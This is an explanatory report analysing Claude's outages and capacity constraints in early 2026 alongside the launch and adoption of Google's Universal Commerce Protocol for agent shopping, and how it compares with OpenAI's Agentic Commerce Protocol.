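Anthropic's status page carried no incident reports from 27 December 2025 to 6 January 2026, according to *Claude AI* (2026), a day-by-day list that combines Anthropic's own reports with outages inferred from users' complaints. The reports resumed on 7 January and continued for the rest of the month.

Those eleven quiet days included most of the week in which Pro and Max subscribers had twice their usual allowance. The servers may have handled the load because many business customers were away. But companies also tend to change their software less over the holidays, and such changes are another common cause of outages.

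The table lists the month's main incidents in which Claude returned errors. Most of the times run from Anthropic's first notice to its last.

| Date | Time (UTC) | Duration | Affected | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | 09:09–10:04 | 55 min | Opus 4.5 | None |
| 10 January | 14:33–15:41 | 1 h 8 min | Sonnet 4.5 with long context | Unknown |
| 12 January | 18:10–20:14 | 2 h 4 min | Multiple models | None in this report |
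| 12 January | 19:21–20:14 | 53 min | Opus 4.5 | None in this report |
| 13 January | 07:27–07:49 | 22 min | Opus 4.5 | Wrong configuration spread requests unevenly |
| 14 January | 08:34–14:17 | 5 h 43 min | Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | Software deployment reduced serving capacity |
| 20 January | 16:41–17:34 | 53 min | Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | Unknown |
| 21 January | about 14:00–15:26 | 1 h 26 min | Sonnet 4.5 | Too little compute allocated to meet demand |
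| 22 January | 16:06–16:49 | 43 min | Claude website, Claude Code | None |
| 22 January | 22:19–22:26 | 7 min | Claude website, API, Claude Code | None |
| 25 January | 08:05–09:57 | 1 h 52 min until the fix | Opus 4.5 | None |
| 28 January | 11:30–11:50 | 20 min | Opus 4.5 | None |
| 28 January | 13:41–14:12 | 31 min | Opus 4.5 | None |

Two of the rows come from copies kept by IsDown, a company that monitors status pages: *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026) for 10 January and *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026) for 20 January. These copies appear to leave out the explanations Anthropic sometimes adds later, so Anthropic may have given a cause for both incidents.

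Other kinds of faults also occurred that month. Sonnet 4.5 was slow for about five hours on 8 January. The next day, some new subscribers paid two or three times without getting access. On 15 January, compaction had problems for about ten hours, which would have most affected people with long agent sessions.

### What the status page can show

Opus 4.5 is named in eight of the thirteen incidents in the table. Couch mostly used this model in Claude Code, and Willison's screenshots show Cowork running it too. Heavy demand from agents could explain the pattern, because Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model. Another possible explanation is that engineers were still adjusting the servers for a newer model.

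The incident reports rarely help to decide between such explanations. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5* (2026), the report for 7 January, is typical. In four short notices, the company wrote that it was investigating, had identified the issue, had put a fix in place and had resolved the incident, but it never described the fault. Only three of the reports in the table have a postmortem, an explanation that Anthropic adds after a fault is over.

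The reports also do not give the share of requests that failed. But GitHub, which offers Claude in its Copilot service, reported an error rate of 4.5% for Opus 4.5 between about 10:20 and 11:25 UTC on 14 January and attributed it to its upstream provider (*Claude Opus 4.5 model experiencing degraded performance*, 2026). GitHub saw no problems with other models, although Anthropic's report covers Sonnet 4.5 as well. GitHub also referred to its Claude "providers", so some of its requests may have gone to servers that the fault did not affect.

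An error rate of 4.5% means that about one request in 22 fails. Somebody asking a single question would probably not notice, but an agent that takes 50 steps has only about a 10% chance of finishing without a failure (0.955⁵⁰), assuming that failures are independent. Automatic retries would rescue many of these sessions, with some delay. Even so, an error rate this low can disturb most of the long sessions running at the time.

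The times on the status page are approximate too. On 21 January, Anthropic posted its first notice 44 minutes after the errors began. On 22 January, according to *Claude AI*, users were complaining by 15:44 and again by 22:15. Anthropic posted its first notices of these problems at 16:06 (*Elevated errors on claude.ai*, 2026) and 22:19 (*Elevated error rates on claude.ai and API*, 2026). The second incident officially lasted seven minutes, but users complained for 35.

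Anthropic's status page may not list every disruption. StatusGator's *Claude Outage History* (2026) includes one in late January that lasted just over six hours, which StatusGator detected through users' reports and Anthropic did not acknowledge. StatusGator sells outage monitoring, and users' reports alone can't show where a fault lay. But if this disruption was real, it lasted longer than any incident in the table.

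Other durations on the page are too long. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) shows that, in the 25 January incident, the company applied a fix within two hours but was still monitoring the result 19 hours later. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) counts this incident as lasting over 30 hours. It lists 24 incidents totalling 88.8 hours for Anthropic in January, but counting the 25 January incident only until the fix would reduce the total to about 60 hours. For OpenAI, it lists 14 incidents totalling 44.8 hours, including one of over 29 hours that affected subscription renewals. IsDown warns against ranking the companies by these figures, since a company with more incidents may just report them more openly.

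### Anthropic's three explanations

The earliest postmortem, *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), covers 12 and 13 January. Anthropic wrote that a configuration mismatch between its servers caused the load balancer, the system that distributes requests among them, to overload some of them. The servers as a whole may have had spare capacity.

Demand could still have influenced whether a wrong setting caused an outage or went unnoticed. Suppose a wrong setting sends half of all requests to four of ten equal servers. If demand would fill 70% of the ten servers' capacity when spread evenly, the four would be about 88% full, which is slow but workable. If demand would fill 85%, the four would receive 106% of what they can handle, while the other six would be only 71% full.

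The deployment of a new software version caused the outage of 14 January. According to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026), the deployment temporarily reduced serving capacity, and the company restored it by returning to the earlier version. Anthropic put the recovery time at about four hours, although its notices span nearly six. A first fix at 09:34 evidently did not last, because at 10:16 the company announced again that it had identified the issue. Recovery took almost exactly four hours from that announcement, and the errors that GitHub measured began at 10:20.

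A fault of this kind does more damage when there is little spare capacity. Anthropic did not disclose how much it lost, so take 15% as an example. The simple queue model used earlier for a nearly full server gives these delays, measured against an idle one:

| Load before the fault | Delay before | Load after losing 15% of capacity | Delay after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times | 71% | 3.4 times |
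| 80% | 5 times | 94% | 17 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 106% | Grows without limit |

A company with ample spare capacity can take servers offline for an update with little effect on its customers, but one running at 90% of capacity has to turn some customers away. The errors of 14 January are therefore consistent with very high demand, but they are equally consistent with moderate demand and a deployment that disabled a large share of the servers. There is some reason to doubt that demand was at its peak, because the errors began at 12:30 a.m. in San Francisco and 3:30 a.m. in New York, although the working day had started in Europe.

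Users get the same 529 error whether requests have increased or capacity has fallen, so they can't tell which has happened. StatusGator notes that some people reported overload errors during what appears to be the first incident of 28 January. Anthropic gave no cause for that incident in its report, *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5* (2026). The errors returned within two hours, and in a second report with the same title Anthropic described them as a repeat of the earlier incident. This suggests that its first fix had not dealt with the cause.

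Anthropic directly blamed demand only once, for the problems on 21 January. In *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026), it attributed errors and slow responses on the API to "insufficient compute capacity allocated to meet demand". The problems began at about 14:00 UTC, nine in the morning in New York and mid-afternoon in much of Europe. They also affected Dust, a company that offers assistants based on Claude. Dust warned that these might be slow or unavailable, and Pingoru's *Elevated Errors on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet* (2026) records the disruption at Dust as lasting 39 minutes.

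Each server has to hold a model's weights in memory before it can answer requests for that model, so a company allocates its servers among its models in advance. A company with 100 servers might run Opus on 60 and Sonnet on 40. If demand requires 50 servers for Opus and 44 for Sonnet, Sonnet users get errors although ten Opus servers are free. The company can fix this by moving four of them to Sonnet. If demand requires 60 for Opus and 44 for Sonnet, the company is four servers short, and moving servers only changes which customers get errors.

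Anthropic ended the shortage of 21 January by adding servers, 42 minutes after its first notice, so it must have had chips it could reassign. They may have been idle, or Anthropic may have taken them from another model or from research, which would have moved the shortage somewhere less visible. The company also promised better monitoring to detect such constraints earlier, which suggests that it had misjudged demand for one model that morning. The incident does not show that Anthropic had run out of chips altogether.

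The report also shows that at least one capacity issue appeared on Anthropic's status page in January, although Anthropic later said that such issues do not appear there.

### Did Cowork bring down Opus 4.5?

After Cowork's release, a story spread that its first users had overwhelmed Opus 4.5. The investment bank Morgan Stanley repeated it in a note to clients, according to a summary posted by the social media account Wall St Engine and quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Codes #3*. The summary mentions anecdotes that heavier usage after the launch crashed Opus 4.5 and hit rate limits, which are separate problems.

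The first incident on the day of the release probably began too early for this explanation. *Claude AI* records user complaints of server overload and other failures from 18:08 UTC on 12 January. Anthropic posted its first notice at 18:10, according to *Elevated rate of errors for multiple models* (2026). It had a fix in place by 18:39.

Cowork's exact hour of release is uncertain, but two timestamps narrow it down. Willison's *claude-cowork* (2026), a feed of his posts about the product, dates his review to 21:46 UTC, so Cowork was available before then. A copy of the Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's announcement, saved on 13 January, shows that the discussion was four hours old. If the copy's date is in UTC, the discussion began no earlier than about 19:00 on 12 January. Big announcements from Anthropic usually reach Hacker News quickly. Cowork therefore most likely came out after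 the first incident started and possibly after the fix, though Anthropic could have released it to some users before announcing it.

Cowork is more likely to have contributed to the second incident of the day. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) reports that it began at 19:21 and affected the model that Cowork used. New users could have added to the load on servers that were already receiving more than their share of requests.

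It is unclear, however, which of the 12 January incidents the postmortem covers. Anthropic wrote of about two hours of trouble across "two separate incidents" on 12 and 13 January. The 13 January incident and the first one on 12 January lasted 2 hours 26 minutes combined. With the second one instead, the total is 1 hour 15 minutes. The first total is closer to two hours, but the second pair of reports has the same title and concerns the same model as the postmortem. Either way, Anthropic named a wrong configuration as the root cause and did not mention Cowork.

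Few people could use Cowork that evening, which also makes the story less likely. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent that could threaten dozens* that it was open only to Max subscribers with a Mac. Mowshowitz remarked in *Claude Coworks* that there was little feedback from ordinary users because so few of them paid for Max. He also quoted a description of Cowork as consuming more usage than regular chat, so each user could have added considerable load. But many Max subscribers must already have been using Claude Code, and some of their work in Cowork would have replaced work there.

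On 16 January, Anthropic opened Cowork to Pro subscribers, a larger group. *Claude AI* lists no incidents from that day until 20 January. Three of those four days were a weekend and an American public holiday, when people use Claude less for work, and the list would omit any overload that Anthropic didn't report. Still, if a small group of Max subscribers using Cowork had brought down Opus 4.5 on 12 January, opening it to Pro subscribers should have caused at least some visible trouble.

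### The evidence of growing demand

The evidence that demand was rising is much stronger than the evidence that Cowork caused any particular outage. Axios reported on 12 January that Claude Code had quickly grown more popular over the winter, when developers and hobbyists had time to try it with Anthropic's latest model. Some of this growth came from people switching products. Mowshowitz cited Dan Shipper of the media company Every, who said his office had moved almost entirely to Claude Code with Opus 4.5, though many there had also been using OpenAI's models a month earlier.

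Mowshowitz returned to the subject in *Claude Codes #3*, published after the January remark, under the heading "Server Overload". He wrote that usage was taking off and cited charts from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through a single API. Morgan Stanley's note described the growth in tokens on OpenRouter as "going vertical", but it relied on the same source, so it is not independent confirmation of the charts.

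OpenRouter is also an indirect measure of the load on Anthropic's servers. Its figures leave out Cowork users and people who sign in to Claude Code with a subscription, because their requests go straight to Anthropic. Growth on OpenRouter shows that more developers wanted Claude through the API, and demand from subscribers presumably grew too. But the charts don't measure how much of Anthropic's capacity either group used.

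The same section of *Claude Codes #3* contains evidence against demand as the sole cause. Mowshowitz noted that the worst of the outage on 14 January was reportedly due to a service deployment that took about four hours to fix, but he did not discuss how this fitted with the heading. A nearly full service and a faulty deployment can cause an outage together, as the queue model shows, but neither he nor Anthropic gave a figure for how full the servers were.

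### The block on third-party tools

January's OpenRouter figures are also harder to interpret because Anthropic stopped third-party tools from using Claude subscriptions around the time of Cowork's release. When a subscriber signs in to Claude Code, the program receives a credential that identifies the account. The makers of tools such as Opencode had worked out how to use this credential and make their requests look as if they came from Claude Code, which let users run those tools on a flat-price Claude subscription.

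Claude was still available in these tools, but subscribers who wanted to keep using it there had to start paying by the token, which could be much more expensive for a heavy user like Couch. Some people, including the programmer George Hotz, claimed that Anthropic had cut off OpenRouter and similar services, but Mowshowitz pointed out that those services could still use the API.

Supporters of the block argued that the practice had always violated Anthropic's terms of service. Marcos Nils, a developer whom Mowshowitz quoted, wrote that the tools' makers knew they were breaking the rules, and that nobody had received a different service from the one they paid for. Mowshowitz described the subscription as a special deal for Anthropic's own products. He thought Anthropic had tolerated a loophole that probably lost it money, and closed it with "demand surging faster than they can spin up servers".

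Part of the case against the block was how Anthropic carried it out. Both Nils and Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic could have handled or explained it better. Mowshowitz had also been more doubtful about the decision itself in *Claude Coworks*. He was inclined to let the tools continue as long as the losses were not too severe, and thought Anthropic was too concerned with becoming profitable quickly. Subscribers could add that their usage limits capped their consumption, whichever program sent the requests.

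That last argument is only partly right. Two people with the same limit can cost Anthropic different amounts, because many subscribers never use their full allowance and those who connected another tool were probably heavier users than most. A tool that used prompt caching less effectively would also need more computing for the same work. Closing the loophole would therefore save serving capacity as well as money, although the available accounts don't show which mattered more to Anthropic.

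The block may have made growth on OpenRouter look larger than it was. Suppose a programmer used 10 million tokens a day through Opencode on a Claude subscription, then switched to paying for them through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's count would rise by 10 million a day, but the load on Anthropic's servers would stay the same. If the price led the programmer to use only 6 million, OpenRouter's count would still rise while the load on Anthropic's servers fell. People who moved to Claude Code instead would not appear in OpenRouter's count.

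Mowshowitz recognised the problem but guessed that it explained only a little of the increase. He may be right, since the charts fit press reports and accounts of offices changing tools. But the block came in the same weeks as the steepest growth, and separating the two would require knowing how many new OpenRouter customers had previously used a subscription.

### How the remark stood at the end of January

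Mowshowitz claimed that use of the products was growing very fast and that this growth was overwhelming the servers. By mid-January, the evidence supported the first point well, at least for Claude Code. The second was plausible but went beyond the public evidence. When he published the claim, Anthropic had already attributed the incidents of 13 and 14 January to a wrong configuration and a faulty deployment.

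Anthropic's explanations deserve some weight. Engineering mistakes are a less flattering cause than popular products, so the company had little reason to invent them, although it may have wanted to avoid telling business customers that it was short of capacity. The two postmortems are also only a few sentences long, and an engineer who finds the setting that triggered an outage may not ask whether the servers would have kept running with more spare capacity.

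The shortage of 21 January gave Mowshowitz's remark some support, but it came several days later, affected one model and lasted less than an hour and a half. Anthropic had not yet publicly attributed its difficulties to 80-fold growth, as it later did. Judging by January alone, rising demand had probably left the service with less room for mistakes, and a mistake caused the longest outage that Anthropic explained.

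He didn't need information about the servers to make his other claim, that the two products had supplied a large share of the AI news for weeks. He could point to the reports in Axios and Fortune and to coverage by the *Wall Street Journal* and the financial podcast *Odd Lots*. Nobody measured the share, and as a keen user of Claude Code he was likely to find news about it worth reporting. But he decided what was worth covering in his own newsletter, and the separate posts confirm that he had plenty of material. The claim is accurate for Claude Code but premature for Cowork, which had been out for less than a week.

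## Google's Universal Commerce Protocol

The January newsletter also reported that Google had released the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that lets an AI agent buy from any shop that supports it. UCP is unrelated to the load on Anthropic's servers. Google announced the protocol on 11 January 2026 at a retail trade conference. It developed UCP with the retailers Wayfair, Target and Walmart, the marketplace Etsy, and Shopify, whose software runs many online shops. More than 20 companies endorsed it, including Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Stripe. Anyone can use the specification under an open-source licence.

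Online shops differ in how they describe products, work out delivery and take payment. Without a common standard, a shop that wants to sell through several AI assistants has to build a separate connection to each one. In *Under the Hood*, Google's introduction for developers, Handa and Gupta (2026) call this an "N x N integration bottleneck". The marketing news site PPC Land gives the example of fifty assistants and fifty retailers, which would need 2,500 separate connections. With a shared standard, each would build a single connection, or 100 in total.

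### One purchase, step by step

Handa and Gupta demonstrate the protocol with a small flower shop. To buy something there, an agent first fetches the shop's profile, a file that every participating business publishes at the same place on its website. The profile lists what the shop's server can do and which payment services the shop accepts. The flower shop supports checkout, discounts and delivery, and takes Google Pay and Shopify's Shop Pay.

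The agent and the shop then have to agree on which features to use. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol specification, the agent includes the address of its profile in every request. The shop compares the two profiles, keeps the features that both support and chooses the newest version they have in common. It also removes any feature that depends on a missing one. For example, an agent that doesn't support discounts can still buy the flowers but can't use a discount code. If the agent and the shop have no features in common, the shop can reply with a link to its ordinary website, where the shopper can buy without the agent.

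Other companies can add their own features, such as payment by instalments. Each feature's name contains the web domain of the company that created it, and the agent must check that the feature's technical description comes from that domain. This check prevents a stranger from publishing a feature under a bank's name. It doesn't show that the feature is safe or useful, so the agent's makers still have to decide which companies to trust.

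To open a checkout, the agent sends the shop a product code for the roses, a quantity of one and the buyer's name and email address, but no price. The shop replies with a checkout number and a total of $35. The agent uses the checkout number to add the discount code "10OFF", and the shop returns a new total of $31.50. Because the shop calculates every price itself, an agent that has misread a product page can't place an order at the wrong price. Each request carries a unique key, so the shop can recognise a repeated request instead of treating it as a new one.

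The shop gives the checkout a status, which determines what the agent can do next. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* defines six:

| Status | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Something is missing or wrong | The agent corrects the checkout |
| Requires escalation | The shop needs the shopper | The agent sends the shopper to the shop's website |
| Ready for complete | The shop has all it needs | The agent can submit the order |
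| Complete in progress | The shop is processing the order | The agent waits and checks the result |
| Completed | The shop has placed the order | Order tracking begins |
| Canceled | The checkout is invalid or has expired | The agent can start a new one |

By default, a checkout expires after six hours. Once the shop starts processing an order, the agent may not change it or try to complete it again, which reduces the risk of paying twice.

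### Payment and the shopper's part

The flower-shop demonstration stops before payment. In a real purchase through Google, the shopper can pay with Google Pay, using a card and address saved in Google Wallet. The shop receives payment data through the service listed in its profile and doesn't need to meet PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard for businesses that handle card details. Shops that store customers' cards themselves can offer these as a payment option by sending the agent a reference and a short description, but not the card number.

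The shopper normally has to confirm the purchase on a trusted screen. If both sides support a feature based on a related standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the agent can complete the order without a final click. AP2 provides cryptographic proof that the shopper authorised the purchase.

A shop can also require the shopper to step in earlier. *Checkout Capability* gives an example with three problems: a badly formatted phone number, a missing delivery time and an order large enough to need extra verification. The agent should correct the phone number itself, then send the shopper to the shop's website for the other two. The agent must also hand over if it can't properly display a warning, such as one about allergens, that has to stay next to the product.

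Discounts that depend on who the shopper is may need proof. In another example, an agent tells a shop that its user is a student, and the shop provisionally takes 10% off. The order can't go through until the shop confirms the claim or the agent withdraws it. If the agent withdraws it, the price goes back up.

A shop may refuse to let an agent complete a purchase even when no information appears to be missing. In *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, someone building a shopping agent describes sending a request that Shopify's system accepted as valid. The reply contained the products, total, delivery details and buyer, but also a notice that software could not complete this checkout and the shopper had to finish on the shop's website. Supporting the protocol therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can buy everything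 a shop sells.

After the purchase, the shop's server automatically sends the agent updates about shipping, delivery and returns. The Universal Commerce Protocol website illustrates this with a suitcase that arrives on 11 January. The next day, the shop records a refund of the full $265.50 because the suitcase is defective.

The shop remains the merchant of record, or legal seller. It sets the prices, delivers the goods and handles refunds. However, it gives up some control over how customers reach it. When people shop through Google, Google decides which products to show them and can see what they are considering before the shop knows they are interested.

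### The rival standard from OpenAI and Stripe

OpenAI and Stripe had published their own standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), on 29 September 2025, alongside Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, shops have to apply to join ACP and submit their catalogues, whereas UCP is designed to let agents find shops' profiles on their own.

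This difference is smaller in practice because, although the standard is open to everyone, Google restricts which shops can sell through its own assistants, the largest place to use it. A shop needs an account with Merchant Center, Google's service for retailers, and has to fill in a form expressing interest. Rijo (2026) reports in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* that American shops still had to wait for Google to select them in October 2026.

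According to Mowshowitz, the technology analyst Ben Thompson described ACP as designed specifically for ChatGPT, and UCP as universal but also more complicated, flexible and powerful. Mowshowitz concluded that if UCP was well designed, it would probably win outside ChatGPT, leaving OpenAI's "walled garden" to compete with everyone else combined.

A company with a competing assistant has little to gain from a standard built around ChatGPT, and every assistant that adopts UCP makes it more useful to shops. But a more complicated standard costs more to support, and a shop might decide that ChatGPT's audience is enough. Other companies that make assistants also compete with Google, so they have some reason to be wary of its standard too.

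Shops can use both UCP and ACP. Target and Wayfair helped develop UCP and also supply product data through ACP. Stripe, which helped create ACP, endorsed UCP at its launch and later joined its steering group.

### Adoption during 2026

It is unclear when shoppers could first use UCP. PPC Land reports that Target and Walmart switched on checkout in Google's Gemini assistant and AI Mode, its conversational search, on the day of the announcement. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the statement Mowshowitz quoted that checkout there was "coming soon". Google also wrote on an undated help page for merchants that the feature might appear soon and was available only to selected shops.

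The standard developed quickly. Google and its partners added product catalogues and shopping carts in March. On 24 April, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the Tech Council, which guides the technical work, bringing its membership to ten. In May, Google brought checkout to ordinary search results and announced an expansion to hotels and food delivery, and to Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. A new version of the specification followed on 25 August. Two days later, Google added hotel booking to AI Mode with ten partners.

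Few websites had adopted UCP independently by then. In May, the software company Originality.ai scanned more than 3 million websites and found a UCP profile on only 26, or about one in 115,000. None of the 26 belonged to a company that had developed or endorsed the standard. This count understates adoption, because a shop can sell through Google without publishing its own profile. Still, it suggests that shops were joining Google's service much more readily than opening themselves to agents in general.

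On 15 October, Google launched Universal Cart, its largest consumer product based on UCP, in Search and the Gemini app in the United States (Ganapathy, 2026, *An intelligent new shopping cart*). The cart holds products from several retailers and tracks price drops. Shoppers can pay inside the cart or finish on the retailer's own site (Southern, 2026, *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*). The first retailers included Nike, Sephora, Target and Walmart. Google had promised in May to bring the cart to YouTube and Gmail too, but neither had it at launch, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube*. Google also had not disclosed what retailers pay or how the cart ranks them.

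Expansion abroad was slower than the May announcement had suggested. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google launches Universal Cart in the US, with checkout built into Search* that when the cart launched, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom were still next on Google's list, and the European Union was not on it. Retailers in Canada and Australia would not get the Merchant Center tools that American shops use to set up UCP until 2027.

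### OpenAI changes course

OpenAI, meanwhile, retreated from selling products inside ChatGPT. It wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (24 March 2026) that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough, and that it would let shops use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. It extended ACP so that shops could send product information and promotions to ChatGPT. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair were already doing so. Walmart launched an app within ChatGPT that used its own payment system and loyalty programme.

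Walmart's experience may help explain the change. The company reported that shoppers who could buy inside ChatGPT through Instant Checkout were about a third as likely to buy as those who followed links to Walmart's website. The two groups of shoppers may have differed, or Walmart may have offered them different products. The result is also specific to ChatGPT's checkout, so it doesn't show how well products sell through UCP. Still, it gives retailers a reason to be cautious about any checkout that keeps customers away from their own sites.

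OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents, called dots, pay on shops' websites. The user reviews the items and total before approving each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint. The card network then issues a payment token, a temporary stand-in for the card. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). At first, only American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro could use the wallet.

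ChatGPT Wallet addresses the same problem as UCP in a different way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), businesses can accept it with their existing systems. This could spare shops from having to adopt a new checkout standard, but they still have to allow agents to use their sites. Constantin reports that some websites block agents by accident, and that fraud-detection systems may reject legitimate purchases. Other companies exclude agents deliberately. United Airlines said it would stop them from booking tickets, and Amazon does not let them buy on its platform, although it has a seat on UCP's Tech Council.

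### Has Mowshowitz's expectation held?

By December 2026, UCP was ahead of ACP outside ChatGPT, at least in industry support. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had all joined its council, and Google had made it available to American shoppers in Search. ACP had become mainly a way to supply ChatGPT with product information.

But it was too early to call this a win. Amazon's example shows that a company can sit on the council without letting agents buy from it, and the main live uses of UCP were on Google's own services. PPC Land also notes that Google remained the dominant contributor and had not handed the standard to a neutral foundation. For most shops, supporting UCP therefore meant meeting Google's requirements, which made it less open than the alternative Mowshowitz had in mind.

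The contest he expected had also become less clear-cut. OpenAI was sending shoppers to retailers' own checkouts, which made ChatGPT less of a walled garden, and large retailers worked with both OpenAI and Google. Both standards could succeed, since a shop could use ACP to appear in ChatGPT and UCP to sell through Google.

### Prices and "exclusive" discounts

Mowshowitz warned about another UCP feature, which lets retailers offer a discount only through the protocol. He pointed out that they could raise the list price first and then advertise an "exclusive discount". If the flower shop raised its $35 bouquet to $40 and gave agents 10% off, the shopper would pay $36, a dollar more than before, while appearing to save $4. In Google's demonstration, the shop's reply includes the current price and the discount but no earlier price, so an agent would need another source to detect the increase.

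Lindsay Owens, a critic of the plan, argued that combining people's searches and conversations with retailers' records would allow surveillance pricing, in which companies use what they know about someone to decide what to charge. Google replied on 13 January, within days of the launch, that retailers could not show higher prices on Google than on their own sites. This rule would also discourage the trick Mowshowitz described, because the flower shop would have to charge $40 on its own website too and might lose customers there. But a shop could still raise its price everywhere before announcing a discount.

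By November, Google's product panels in Search had buttons for adding a product to the cart or buying it immediately. *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons* (Rijo, 2026) describes a $70 case that a discount code reduced by 15% to $59.50.

Some evidence suggests that people pay more when they shop through an AI assistant, but it doesn't show that retailers are inflating prices. The company Productrise tracked more than 2 million listings from 9 to 31 August and found that the same products were 21.6% more expensive in AI Mode than in ordinary Google search on the same day. In almost half of the comparisons, however, the two services listed different sellers first. AI Mode may have favoured more expensive shops, which could explain the difference even if no shop changed its prices.

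## February to April 2026: tighter limits, outages and complaints about quality

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by about $8 billion in 2025 and by about $21 billion in the first four months of 2026. It was roughly $9 billion at the new year and had reached $14 billion by 12 February, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised another $30 billion from investors. The Information reported $19 billion two months into the year, and Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* gives $30 billion for April.

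Claude Code grew faster than the company as a whole. By 12 February its annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than twice the figure at the start of the year. That was about 18% of Anthropic's total, up from roughly 11–14% in November. Weekly users had also doubled since 1 January, and business subscriptions had quadrupled. Data centres take much longer than six weeks to build, so Anthropic had to serve the new users mostly with chips it already had or could rent at short notice.

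Revenue is only a rough guide to server load. During the spring Anthropic was moving business customers from flat rates to payment by the token, which can raise revenue even if nobody uses Claude more. Higher prices can also make spending grow faster than use. Dylan Patel, who runs the research company SemiAnalysis, wrote in a post quoted in *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* that his staff had spent $6,000 on Claude Code in one day in February, up from less than $1,000 a day two weeks earlier. Anthropic had just introduced a faster and much more expensive version of its Opus 4.6 model, which may explain part of the increase.

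### The count of GitHub commits

SemiAnalysis also produced the most widely quoted estimate of how much software Claude Code was writing. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code, and a commit is a set of changes saved there. In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) used GitHub data to estimate that Claude Code wrote 4% of all public commits in early February. They expected the share to exceed 20% by the end of the year.

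Mowshowitz pointed out that the 4% covers only commits labelled as Claude Code's, and that the real share must be higher. Claude Code can label a commit with a line naming Claude as an author, but users can switch this off or delete the line. A programmer who copies Claude's code into a file and saves it by hand leaves no label either. The count also omits private projects, where many companies keep their code, and Claude Code's share there could be higher or lower.

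On 12 February Anthropic cited "a recent analysis" with the same 4% figure and said the share had doubled in a month. That analysis was probably SemiAnalysis's own, so it doesn't confirm the figure independently. The forecast of 20% in December was more cautious than it sounds. If the share had kept doubling every month, it would have passed 20% in April. Reaching 20% in December required a gain of only about 1.5 percentage points a month, less than the 2 points gained the month before.

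Commit counts show how widely people had adopted Claude Code, but they are a poor measure of how much server capacity it used. A corrected spelling mistake and a new 5,000-line program each count as one commit, and an agent that reads files for an hour without saving anything is not counted.

O'Laughlin and his colleagues also forecast that a lack of compute would limit Anthropic's growth. They based their revenue forecast on a building-by-building record of the data centres available to Anthropic and OpenAI, assuming that more compute means more revenue. Because the forecast assumes that compute is the limiting factor, it can't show that demand would otherwise have grown faster. SemiAnalysis also sells the models behind the forecast. But they made the prediction before most of the spring's outages and restrictions, and Anthropic's own statements soon supported it.

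### The outage of 2 March

On the morning of Monday, 2 March, thousands of people could not use Claude. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude hit by widespread service outage* (2026) reports that most of those who complained got errors when they tried to log in. Complaints on Downdetector, a website that collects them, peaked at nearly 2,000 at about 11:40 UTC, according to Carrier Management (2026).

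Anthropic posted its first notice at 11:49 and declared the incident over at 15:47. At 12:21 it wrote in *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026) that the API was working as intended and that the problem was with the Claude website and the "login/logout paths". At 13:37 it added that some API methods were also failing. It did not publish a cause.

Anthropic told reporters that morning that it was experiencing "unprecedented demand for Claude over the last week". Most of that surge followed a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department and had little to do with agents. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to allow the use of Claude for surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI agreed within hours to supply its own models for classified work. Some people then called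 for a boycott of ChatGPT, and the Claude app went to the top of Apple's App Store. The number of free users had risen by more than 60% since January, and paying subscribers had more than doubled since October.

A shortage of model capacity probably did not cause the login failure. Logging in uses ordinary servers and a database, not the chips that run the model. If those chips had been full, the API should have refused requests for the busiest models, but Anthropic found it working half an hour into the incident. Some doubt remains because some API methods failed an hour later and Anthropic did not say which ones. The rush of new users could still have overloaded the login system, since each had to create an account and sign in. More AI chips would not have prevented an outage caused in that way.

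*Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026) attributes a similar outage on 11 March to Anthropic's main database, which had become very slow after routine maintenance. For nearly three hours, people could not sign in to Claude Code or renew an expired sign-in, but API requests worked normally. Programmers who were already signed in could presumably keep working until their sign-in expired.

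Anthropic was investigating errors in Opus 4.6 by 16:50 on 2 March, about an hour after the login problem ended. IsDown's *Elevated errors in claude.ai, cowork, platform, claude code* (2026) records a further incident that day, which lasted about seven hours and which it classes as minor. A shortage of capacity is a more plausible cause of the Opus errors, because they affected a particular model, but no published explanation confirms this or rules it out.

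### How often the API was available

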